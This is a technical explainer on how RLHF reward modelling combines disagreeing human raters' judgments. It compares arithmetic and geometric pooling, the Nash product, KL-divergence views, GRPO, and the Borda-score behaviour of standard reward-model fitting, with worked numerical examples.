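# Geometric and arithmetic ways of combining human judgments in reward modelling

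## What are the ways to combine raters' judgments into one reward?

In reward modelling, developers turn human judgments of an AI system's outputs into a numerical score, the reward, which later training tries to increase. The raters who supply these judgments often disagree. The usual reward model gives each response a single score, so some rule has to combine their judgments, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately. Arithmetic rules add the judgments and divide by how many there are, while geometric rules multiply them, and the two can favour different responses given the same judgments.

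### How feedback becomes a reward

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then show raters two or more of the model's responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since most people find it far easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, which is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

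The final stage includes a brake. The policy maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy can wander off and exploit mistakes in the reward model. How hard the brake bites also matters for anyone combining judgments. When it is weak, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, even a small gap between two rewards can shift a large share of the policy's output. A rule that puts one response ahead by a hair may end up deciding what users see.

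Besides comparisons, RLHF can use raters' scores or their rankings of a group of responses, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) mention in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. With scores, the reward model can simply learn to predict the number a rater would give.

### Odds, log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

A rater comparing responses A and B has some probability p of preferring A. The odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 0.99 gives odds of 99 and log-odds of about 4.6.

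The probability and odds scales differ most near certainty. Increasing a probability from 0.50 to 0.59 raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while the same increase from 0.90 to 0.99 raises them from 9 to 99. This stretching near 0 and 1 causes most of the difference between combining probabilities arithmetically and geometrically.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these quantities to rewards. It assumes that

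log-odds of preferring A to B = r(A) − r(B)

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences enter it, as Liu and colleagues note: add ten to the reward of every response and no predicted choice changes. Comparisons therefore never reveal where a reward's zero lies, which is awkward for any rule that needs one.

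### The four rules

The arithmetic mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean of n positive numbers is the nth root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of the average of their logarithms. For 1 and 9, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, and a single number close to zero lowers the geometric mean sharply.

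Averaging ratings takes the arithmetic mean of the scores s that the n raters give to a response:

R(A) = (s₁(A) + s₂(A) + … + sₙ(A)) / n

The response with the highest mean wins.

Averaging probabilities, or linear pooling, does the same with each rater's probability of preferring A to B:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A wins if the result is above 0.5.

Geometric pooling starts from the geometric mean of the raters' probabilities for each option:

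G(A) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

G(B) = ((1−p₁) × (1−p₂) × … × (1−pₙ))^(1/n)

These two numbers generally do not sum to one, so the rule rescales them:

p = G(A) / (G(A) + G(B))

The ratio G(A)/G(B) is the geometric mean of the raters' odds. With two options, geometric pooling is therefore equivalent to averaging the raters' log-odds and, under the Bradley–Terry model, to averaging their rewards. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) reviews linear and geometric pooling as ways of merging expert opinion, a field outside AI where both rules have a long history. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits them into one family of rules, which raise each probability to a power α, add the results across raters, take the root of order α and rescale. Linear pooling is the case α = 1, and geometric pooling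 is the case α = 0.

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies utilities, where a rater's utility u is a number for how good an outcome is for that rater:

N(A) = (u₁(A) − d₁) × (u₂(A) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(A) − dₙ)

Each d is a fallback point, the utility a rater gets if no agreement is reached, and the rule compares only outcomes that leave every rater above their own fallback point. Someone has to choose these points, and changing them can change which outcome wins. In one version that Park and colleagues discuss, each rater's fallback point is the lowest reward that rater assigns to anything. The "multiplicative pooling" in Dietrich and List has a similar name but is a different rule, which multiplies probabilities.

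### Two worked examples

In the comparison example, five raters choose between responses A and B. Four of them choose A with probability 0.65 each, and the fifth chooses A with probability 0.01.

| | Probability of preferring A | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 to 4, each | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| Rater 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.522 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.396 | 0.65 | −0.42 |

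Averaging the raters' probabilities gives A 0.522, so A wins. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives A a probability of 0.396, so B wins. The results differ because, on the log-odds scale, the four mild preferences add up to only about 2.5 in favour of A, while the fifth rater alone contributes 4.6 against.

The result of geometric pooling depends on how strongly the fifth rater disagrees. If that rater's probability were 0.10 instead of 0.01, geometric pooling would also favour A; the result changes at just under 0.08. Averaging the probabilities favours A whatever the fifth rater's view, because even a probability of zero would leave the average at 0.52.

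In the rating example, five raters score A and B on a scale from 0 to 10, and zero serves as everyone's fallback point.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 1,296 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 2,048 |

Averaging the ratings picks A, and the Nash product, which multiplies them, picks B. Moving from A to B lowers four raters' scores from 6 to 4 and raises the fifth rater's from 1 to 8. The total drops by one point, so the mean falls. The product depends on the ratio by which each score changes. The four lower scores, each two thirds of what it was, would together cut the product to about a fifth, but the fifth score rises eightfold, so the product increases overall.

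In both examples, a majority mildly favours A, one rater strongly objects, and the geometric rule gives the result the objector prefers. The two geometric rules can still give different results, because one multiplies odds and the other multiplies utilities.

### Errors and differences in values

Whether the fifth rater should prevail depends on why the raters disagree. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, and one model answers Jacob Zuma while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa. Raters who split over this pair disagree about a fact, so one side is mistaken. The fifth rater might be careless, or might be the only one who looked up the answer. Now suppose the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters must choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Raters split over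 that pair too, but looking things up would not settle their disagreement.

If raters disagree because they make errors, combining their judgments is an estimation problem, and a good rule tends to give the right answer. Conitzer and colleagues connect this case to work on "epistemic democracy", the use of voting to settle questions of fact. If raters disagree because they want different things, there is no right answer to estimate, and choosing a rule means deciding whose wishes count and for how much. This is the subject of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Both cases can produce the same numbers, since a probability of 0.65 can express moderate confidence that A is correct or a slight liking for its style.

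RLHF methods mostly assume the first case, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as one true reward function that everyone's choices reflect, apart from noise. Some evidence fits this assumption. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project that trained a model to write summaries, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the project's researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if individual mistakes cancelled out. The researchers agreed with one another in only 65% to 80% of cases, depending on difficulty, but in about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Discussion can correct errors, but it can also lead a small team to adopt a shared taste, so this increase is weaker evidence for the assumption than it looks.

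For open-ended requests, most disagreement between raters doesn't seem to come from error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, it found raters on opposite sides in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. The length and detail of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Mistakes in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, so these percentages are rough, but they would have to have misclassified many cases for error to explain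 most of the disagreement.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces rater error to causes such as sloppiness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces, all of which a developer can reduce with better training and design. Clearer instructions will not remove disagreement between raters who want different things. A real dataset contains both rater error and differences in preference, so no single test can settle which of the four rules is best.

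### What each rule needs from raters

Averaging ratings requires a score from each rater, on a scale that means roughly the same thing to everyone. A rater who uses the whole range from 1 to 5 has more influence on the average than one who uses only 3 and 4. The Nash product also requires scores, plus a fallback point for each rater.

Of the four methods, linear pooling needs the least information from each rater. It averages the raters' probabilities, and a developer can estimate that average by asking many randomly chosen raters for one choice each and counting the results. This doesn't work for geometric pooling, because a single choice, read as a probability, is 0 or 1, and its log-odds are infinite. Geometric pooling needs a usable probability for each rater, which a developer can get by asking the same rater many times, asking for the probability outright, or fitting a separate reward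 model to each rater's choices. Park and colleagues develop the last two options and argue that raters could divide probability among several answers with little extra work.

Most training data would not support that. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical data for a reward model as bare comparison labels, which record only which response a rater chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early RLHF model InstructGPT, reports that its team of about 40 screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That figure measures how often two people chose the same response, but not intensity, meaning how strongly each of them preferred it. If the five raters in the comparison example each picked the response they lean towards, the record would be four votes for A and one for B, whether the fifth rater's probability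 was 0.01 or 0.30.

Preference data often do not record whether raters disagreed. The summarisation project usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have a single rater for each item or merge several raters' labels into one consensus label.

The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied contain more information. In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair and say whether the better response is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters per pair score each response from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2 first came out with only the mean scores, so its users had to combine ratings by arithmetic mean. Nobody can recover products of 1,296 and 2,048 from means of 5.0 and 4.8, for example. A later release added the individual scores.

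## Why is averaging rewards the same as taking the geometric mean of odds?

A developer who averages the raters' rewards is using geometric pooling, perhaps without knowing it. Bradley–Terry rewards are on a logarithmic scale, so adding rewards multiplies the odds.

### The identity

Suppose a developer has fitted a separate reward function rᵢ to each rater's choices. If oᵢ stands for rater i's odds of preferring A to B, the Bradley–Terry model gives

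rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) = log oᵢ

Let R be the arithmetic mean of the n reward functions. Its lead for A over B is the mean of the individual leads:

R(A) − R(B) = (log o₁ + log o₂ + … + log oₙ) / n

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so

R(A) − R(B) = log (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The mean reward, read through the same Bradley–Terry formula, thus predicts odds equal to the geometric mean of the raters' odds.

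In the comparison example, suppose the first four raters each give A a reward of 0.62 and B a reward of 0, and the fifth gives A 0 and B 4.60. The mean rewards are about 0.50 for A and 0.92 for B. B's lead of 0.42 gives A a probability of 0.396, the same as geometric pooling does.

With more than two responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by giving response a the probability

Pᵢ(a) = exp(rᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ

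where the normalising constant Zᵢ is the sum of exp(rᵢ) over all the responses on offer. The geometric mean of the Pᵢ(a) is exp(R(a)) divided by the geometric mean of the Zᵢ. That divisor is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and the identity holds for any number of responses.

Any worry about geometric pooling therefore applies equally to averaging rewards. For example, if the fifth rater's probability of preferring A fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability predicted from the mean reward would fall from 0.396 to 0.29. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-person example in which geometric pooling combines probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 into about 0.03, while their arithmetic mean is 0.25.

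The identity applies to rewards fitted separately for each rater and then averaged. Fitting one reward model to all the raters' comparisons at once can give a different answer.

### Naming the scale

Whether a rule is arithmetic or geometric depends on the scale used. The table assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with ratings and utilities in log-odds.

| Rule | On probabilities | On log-odds | On utilities |
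|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ratings | Geometric mean, rescaled | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean |
| Averaging probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Neither | Neither |
| Geometric pooling | Geometric mean, rescaled | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean |
| Nash product | Neither | Geometric mean, for log-odds against the fallback | Geometric mean, measured from the fallback |

Two of the rows are identical, so under these assumptions only three of the four rules are distinct. The Nash product differs from the others because it multiplies raters' utilities above the fallback point, whereas geometric pooling adds them. If the fallback is itself a response, each of these utilities is the rater's log-odds of preferring the new response to the fallback.

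The rating example shows how much the units matter. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, a rater who gives A a 6 and B a 4 prefers A with probability 0.88, and the fifth rater, who gives them 1 and 8, prefers A with probability of about 0.001. The mean scores of 5.0 and 4.8 give A a 0.55 probability of winning, the same as geometric pooling of the five probabilities. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 instead, while multiplying the scores still favors B.

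Real ratings aren't in units of log-odds. Suppose each rater's scores equal their reward multiplied by a scale factor. If all raters have the same factor, the mean rating ranks responses the same way geometric pooling does. But if the factors differ, it ranks them the way weighted geometric pooling does, where a rater with twice the factor gets twice the weight.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) derive the same rule, geometric pooling, from probabilities in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat the logarithm of each probability as a utility, take a weighted sum, then exponentiate and rescale to get probabilities again. They study competing tendencies inside one neural network, but the algebra is the same for raters.

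### Park and colleagues' theorem

Park and colleagues appear to have been the first to set out the link for human feedback, as one case of a more general claim. They begin with a family of ways to average rewards:

R_α = (1/α) × log( (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)) / n )

At α = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary mean. The result moves towards the highest reward as α rises and towards the lowest as α falls. If two raters give rewards of 0 and 4, the result is 0.7 at α = −1, 2 at α = 0 and 3.3 at α = 1.

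Each member of this family is paired with the probability pool that has the same α, which is geometric pooling at α = 0 and linear pooling at α = 1. The theorem states that, for every α, combining the rewards and then computing probabilities gives the same result as computing each rater's probabilities and then pooling them. It assumes the Plackett–Luce model and a common lower bound on all raters' rewards.

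At α = 0 this is the identity above, and it needs no bound. Elsewhere the normalising constants cause trouble. Since exp(rᵢ(a)) equals Zᵢ × Pᵢ(a), combining the rewards first gives

exp(R_α(a)) = ( (Z₁^α × P₁(a)^α + … + Zₙ^α × Pₙ(a)^α) / n )^(1/α)

This is the matching pool with an extra weight of Zᵢ^α on each rater. The weights cancel if all the Zᵢ are equal, but a common lower bound does not make them equal. In the comparison example, every rater's lowest reward is 0, so the bound holds, but Z is 2.86 for each of the first four raters and 100 for the fifth. At α = 1, the fifth rater has 35 times the weight of each of the others. Combining rewards gives A a probability of 0.076, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.522.

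The proof in the paper's appendix instead derives the equality of the constants from a common upper bound on rewards. That doesn't follow either, although the constants are fairly close if every rater reaches the bound. With two responses and a top reward of 0 for every rater, each Z lies between 1 and 2. The next table gives the probability of A in the comparison example under three conventions for setting the zero point of each rater's rewards, none of which changes any rater's predicted choices.

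| Convention | Combining rewards, α = 0 | Combining rewards, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's lowest reward is 0 | 0.396 | 0.076 |
| Each rater's highest reward is 0 | 0.396 | 0.560 |
| Each rater's exponentiated rewards sum to 1 | 0.396 | 0.522 |
| *Pooling the probabilities directly* | *0.396* | *0.522* |

The theorem holds again under the third convention, which sets each reward to the logarithm of the rater's probability. A developer can adopt this convention because comparisons determine only the differences between a rater's rewards. But the convention depends on which responses are available. Adding a response changes each rater's Z by a different amount, so the rewards have to be shifted again. The developer can set the rewards once and leave them unchanged only when α = 0.

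Park and colleagues justify the reward family by six axioms. One of these, translation independence, requires that adding constants to the raters' rewards not change which response ranks higher. The whole family satisfies this requirement if every rater receives the same constant. But Park and colleagues allow a different constant for each rater, and only the ordinary mean satisfies that stricter version. The stricter version is the relevant one for comparison data, because comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each rater.

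Another of the six axioms, the Pigou–Dalton principle, says that narrowing the gap between two raters' rewards is an improvement if their total stays the same. Negative values of α satisfy it, while narrowing the gap does not change the ordinary mean. Positive values violate it. At α = 1, for example, rewards of 0 and 4 score higher than rewards of 1 and 3. So the axioms do not support the whole range of α that the paper allows.

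### Why the two ends of the family stand out

The pools are older than their use in human feedback. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, trace the family to work by Cooke in 1991 and a closely related one to Amari in 2007. They also prove that for α between 0 (geometric pooling) and 1 (linear pooling), the logarithm of the pooled probability of any outcome is at least the average of the members' log-probabilities. They construct cases where this fails for α below 0, at outcomes on which the members strongly disagree, and for α above 1, at outcomes on which they agree.

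Geometric pooling gives each option a log-probability at least as high as the average of the individual log-probabilities. Before rescaling, the logarithm of the geometric mean is exactly that average. The unscaled geometric means sum to at most one, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers them. In the comparison example, they are 0.28 for A and 0.43 for B, and rescaling raises them to 0.396 and 0.604. Linear pooling gives 0.522 for A and 0.478 for B, which are also above the unscaled geometric means.

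When raters are estimating a fact, this guarantee means that the pool's logarithmic score, the log of the probability it gave to the true outcome, is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The guarantee has no such meaning when raters disagree about taste, because there is no true outcome to score against. It also gives no reason to prefer one of the two means, since both satisfy it.

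### Two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that serves as the brake in RLHF also separates the two pools. For distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over options x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence from P to Q is the average amount by which P's log-probability exceeds Q's, for options drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. In the comparison example, it is 2.35 from one of the first four raters to the fifth, and 0.99 from the fifth to one of the four. The first figure is larger because the milder rater often picks A, which the fifth rater almost rules out.

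*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) shows that the single distribution q closest to all the raters' distributions depends on the direction in which the developer measures Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Measuring from raters to pool means minimising the sum of the KL(Pᵢ‖q). Only the terms containing log q depend on the choice of q, and in those terms the raters' probabilities enter as a plain sum. If P̄ is their arithmetic mean, then

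sum of KL(Pᵢ‖q) = n × KL(P̄‖q) + a constant

The right-hand side is smallest when q equals P̄, so averaging probabilities is optimal.

Measuring from pool to raters means minimising the sum of the KL(q‖Pᵢ). Now the raters' probabilities enter through their logarithms, which add up to the logarithm of a product. If G is the result of geometric pooling, then

sum of KL(q‖Pᵢ) = n × KL(q‖G) + a constant

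and q = G is optimal. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves a weighted form of this equation and applies it to training with several starting models at once, where separate penalties for leaving each model amount to one penalty for leaving their geometric pool.

The comparison example confirms both results:

| | Summed KL, raters to pool | Summed KL, pool to raters |
|---|---|---|
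| Averaging probabilities (0.522) | 0.82 | 1.85 |
| Geometric pooling (0.396) | 0.98 | 1.69 |

The two directions of KL divergence penalise different mistakes. KL(Pᵢ‖q) becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to something that rater i often chooses, so the best q covers everything that any rater favours. KL(q‖Pᵢ) becomes very large if q gives substantial probability to something that rater i almost never chooses, so the best q avoids anything that a rater nearly rules out. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the first behaviour "zero-avoiding" and the second "zero-forcing". In *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, Ortega (2024) describes a linear pool as an "or", since an option needs support from only one rater, and a geometric pool as an "and", since it needs some support from all of them.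 Razafindralambo and colleagues note that if one rater gives an option a probability of exactly zero, the geometric pool must do so too. The Bradley–Terry model never produces an exact zero from finite rewards, but it can come close enough to have nearly the same effect.

Which direction to use also depends on the developer's goal. To predict the choice of a randomly drawn rater, a developer should measure from raters to pool, because the raters make the choices being predicted. There is more reason to measure from pool to raters if the goal is a system whose choices would seem natural to each rater.

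Reversing the order of the arguments in the KL divergence swaps one mean for the other, and the paper by Park and colleagues contains a slip of this kind. In a theorem that supports a payment scheme for honest reporting, they associate geometric pooling (α = 0) with KL divergence from raters to pool, but that direction gives the arithmetic mean (α = 1). In their own appendix, the divergence approaches this form of KL as α tends to 1. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) matches pools to divergences across the family and pairs both ends correctly.

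### From rewards to policies

Users see a policy's responses, not its rewards, so it matters whether the identity survives reinforcement learning. With the standard KL penalty it does. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the policy being trained. With a penalty of τ × KL(π‖π₀), the optimal policy for a given prompt gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a language model's answers, includes a short proof that this optimum is unique. Training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and a smaller τ makes the growth steeper.

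Now imagine training a separate policy πᵢ on each rater's reward alone, with the same starting model and the same τ. Training on the mean reward instead gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( (r₁(y) + … + rₙ(y)) / (nτ) ) ∝ ( π₁(y) × π₂(y) × … × πₙ(y) )^(1/n)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The starting model appears once in each of the n policies, and the nth root reduces those n copies to one. The policy trained on the mean reward is therefore the geometric pool of the policies that the raters would have obtained alone. The KL results explain why: maximising the mean reward under this penalty is the same as minimising the summed KL divergence from the policy to those individual policies.

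In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the general version, which allows unequal weights and replaces raters with objectives such as safety and helpfulness. They apply it by training one model per objective and multiplying the models' next-word probabilities as they generate text, which avoids retraining for every new set of weights. Combining probabilities word by word only approximates the formula for whole responses, but with three equally weighted objectives, their method improved overall reward by 12.8% compared with averaging the models' parameters.

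A small example shows how much the geometric pool can differ from a mixture. Two raters each have a favourite response that the other dislikes, and both are fairly happy with a third response. The starting model gives each of the three responses a probability of 1/3, and τ is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's rewards | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Rater 2's rewards | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy trained for rater 1 | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.265 |
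| Policy trained for rater 2 | 0.013 | 0.721 | 0.265 |
| Equal mixture of the two policies | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.265 |
| Policy trained on the mean reward | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

The mixture produces one of the two divisive responses almost three quarters of the time, while the policy trained on the mean reward produces the compromise, C, more than half the time. Halving τ lowers the probability of C to 0.12 in the mixture and raises it to 0.79 under the mean reward. But the mean reward favours the compromise only if the raters score it highly enough. If both raters gave C a reward of 1, the policy trained on the mean reward at τ = 1 would produce it only 16% of the time.

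A mixture amounts to picking a rater at random and letting that rater's policy answer, which Lee and colleagues compare to random dictatorship. They measure how well a pool serves a member by the average log-probability that the member's own distribution gives to the pool's outcomes. On this measure, linear pooling can never make one member better off than acting alone without making another worse off. Geometric pooling can make every member better off when there are three or more outcomes, but they show that two members who disagree over only two outcomes cannot both gain, because neither outcome is a compromise.

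### When the penalty changes

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes standard RLHF itself as geometric pooling of the starting model, with weight 1, and a distribution proportional to exp(r), with weight 1/τ. Combined with the result for raters, this means that RLHF on a mean reward pools geometrically twice, first among the raters and then between the raters and the starting model. If the starting model gives a response zero probability, the response keeps zero probability however highly the raters score it.

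These results depend on the penalty, and Shi and colleagues work out the optimum for several others. For example, swapping the two distributions inside the KL penalty replaces the geometric mean of the policies with a form of harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. This is still not a mixture, and low probabilities reduce it even more than they reduce the geometric mean.

The difference matters in practice because a widely used training method departs from the standard penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, scores each response against a group of others to the same prompt and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the policies at which GRPO would settle, ignoring a clipping step that limits each update. They find that its penalty then behaves like KL divergence with the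 two distributions swapped, and that the result is not geometric pooling.

When a prompt has only two possible answers and the groups are very large, GRPO's final probabilities depend on which answer has the higher expected reward but not on how much higher it is, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 3 produce the same policy. The strength of raters' preferences can still decide which answer has the higher expected reward. If GRPO used the standard KL penalty and did not divide by the spread of the rewards, it would match RLHF, and its final policy would again be the geometric mean of the raters' policies.

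## What does ordinary reward-model training compute when raters disagree?

Standard RLHF puts all the raters' comparisons into one dataset and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to them, which amounts to averaging probabilities. Averaging rewards, which is geometric pooling, requires fitting a separate reward to each rater. In the comparison example, standard RLHF picks A, although the mean of the five raters' rewards is higher for B.

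### One pair of responses

Suppose each label comes from a randomly chosen rater and the dataset doesn't record which one. The chance that a label favours A is then the arithmetic mean of the raters' probabilities, p̄. With plenty of labels, training finds the reward gap d = r(A) − r(B) that minimises the loss

−p̄ × log σ(d) − (1 − p̄) × log(1 − σ(d))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p̄, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p̄. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the average probability, whereas the mean reward gives the average of the log-odds.

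In the comparison example, p̄ is 0.522, so the fitted reward is 0.09 higher for A than for B. The mean of the five separate rewards is 0.42 higher for B. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.522 more precise.

The two answers differ because σ is curved. If every rater's log-odds lay between −1 and 1, σ would be close to a straight line, and it would hardly matter whether the averaging came before or after it. The fifth rater's log-odds of −4.60 lie far out where the curve is nearly flat, and there even a much stronger preference barely changes the probability. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, approximate the effect with one extra term:

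p̄ ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ × σ″(d̄) × V

Here d̄ is the raters' mean reward gap, V is the variance of their gaps, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Because σ″(d̄) has the opposite sign to d̄, disagreement moves the average probability towards one half and sometimes past it. In the comparison example, σ(d̄) is 0.396 and V is 4.35. The extra term adds 0.109, giving 0.504, most of the way to the true value of 0.522. Standard training omits this term, so it treats p̄ as if it came from raters who all agreed on the size of the gap.

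### The Borda theorem

With three or more responses, a single reward usually can't reproduce all the average probabilities, because a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters is not itself a Bradley–Terry rater. The fitted reward is therefore a compromise. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A theorem shows that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response, the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores.

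The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the average probability that raters prefer y to z, and let the dataset draw both members of each pair independently from the same distribution. The total loss adds up the one-pair losses, each weighted by how often the pair occurs. At the minimum, its slope with respect to r(y) is zero, so

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

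Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did others later, all assuming that a single Bradley–Terry model had produced the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the ranking result in nearly its present form, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF. Shirali and colleagues extend it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

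Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem by simulation, and the learned reward followed the Borda score rather than mean utility. Each alternative in the simulation is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, half the population gets 2a and the other half gets 0. Mean utility is therefore a throughout, but the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold because half the population now ranks the alternative at the bottom.

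The theorem applies to an idealised fit. A real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters and is trained on few comparisons per prompt. Under those limits, it can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

### Where Borda scores and mean rewards part ways

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups of raters judge summaries by length. Each length's Borda score is based on comparisons with the other two lengths.

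| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's rewards | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2's rewards | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3's rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The Borda score ranks medium summaries first, although nobody likes them much and their mean reward is the lowest. The fitted reward puts them ahead by only 0.013, so the policy would barely shift unless the KL penalty were very weak. That shift would still be in the wrong direction for anyone who wanted to maximize the mean reward.

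The Borda score also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. In another of their examples, two groups of equal size rate three responses. One group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The mean rewards are therefore 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response has the highest mean regardless of which responses the developer samples. The second response also has the highest Borda score when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first has the highest when the third makes up 4%. This change occurs even with infinitely many comparisons, so collecting more data wouldn't prevent it.

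Shirali and colleagues examined how often this happens with real opinions by estimating rewards for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often alternatives were sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the 1,519 questions, including 136 where it could change the top answer. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. Survey answers aren't chatbot responses, and the estimated rewards depend on a model of how people choose, but a fifth of the questions is a large enough share to take the problem seriously.

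Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same distortion as an unequal weighting of raters. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of a response's features and that the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' own rewards. Each rater's weight is their average value of p × (1 − p), where p is their probability of preferring one response in a pair to the other, so raters whose choices are close to 50/50 count more than those who are nearly certain.

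Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores raters whose preferences are extremely strong, but their formula implies only that these raters' influence is capped. For a rater with very strong preferences, the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of the preferences, so weight times strength levels off instead of vanishing. If a typical reward gap is 1 for one rater and 10 for another with the same tastes, the second rater has about twice the influence, whereas averaging rewards would give ten times. Siththaranjan and colleagues object that the cap can let a majority overrule a minority with a great deal at stake, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

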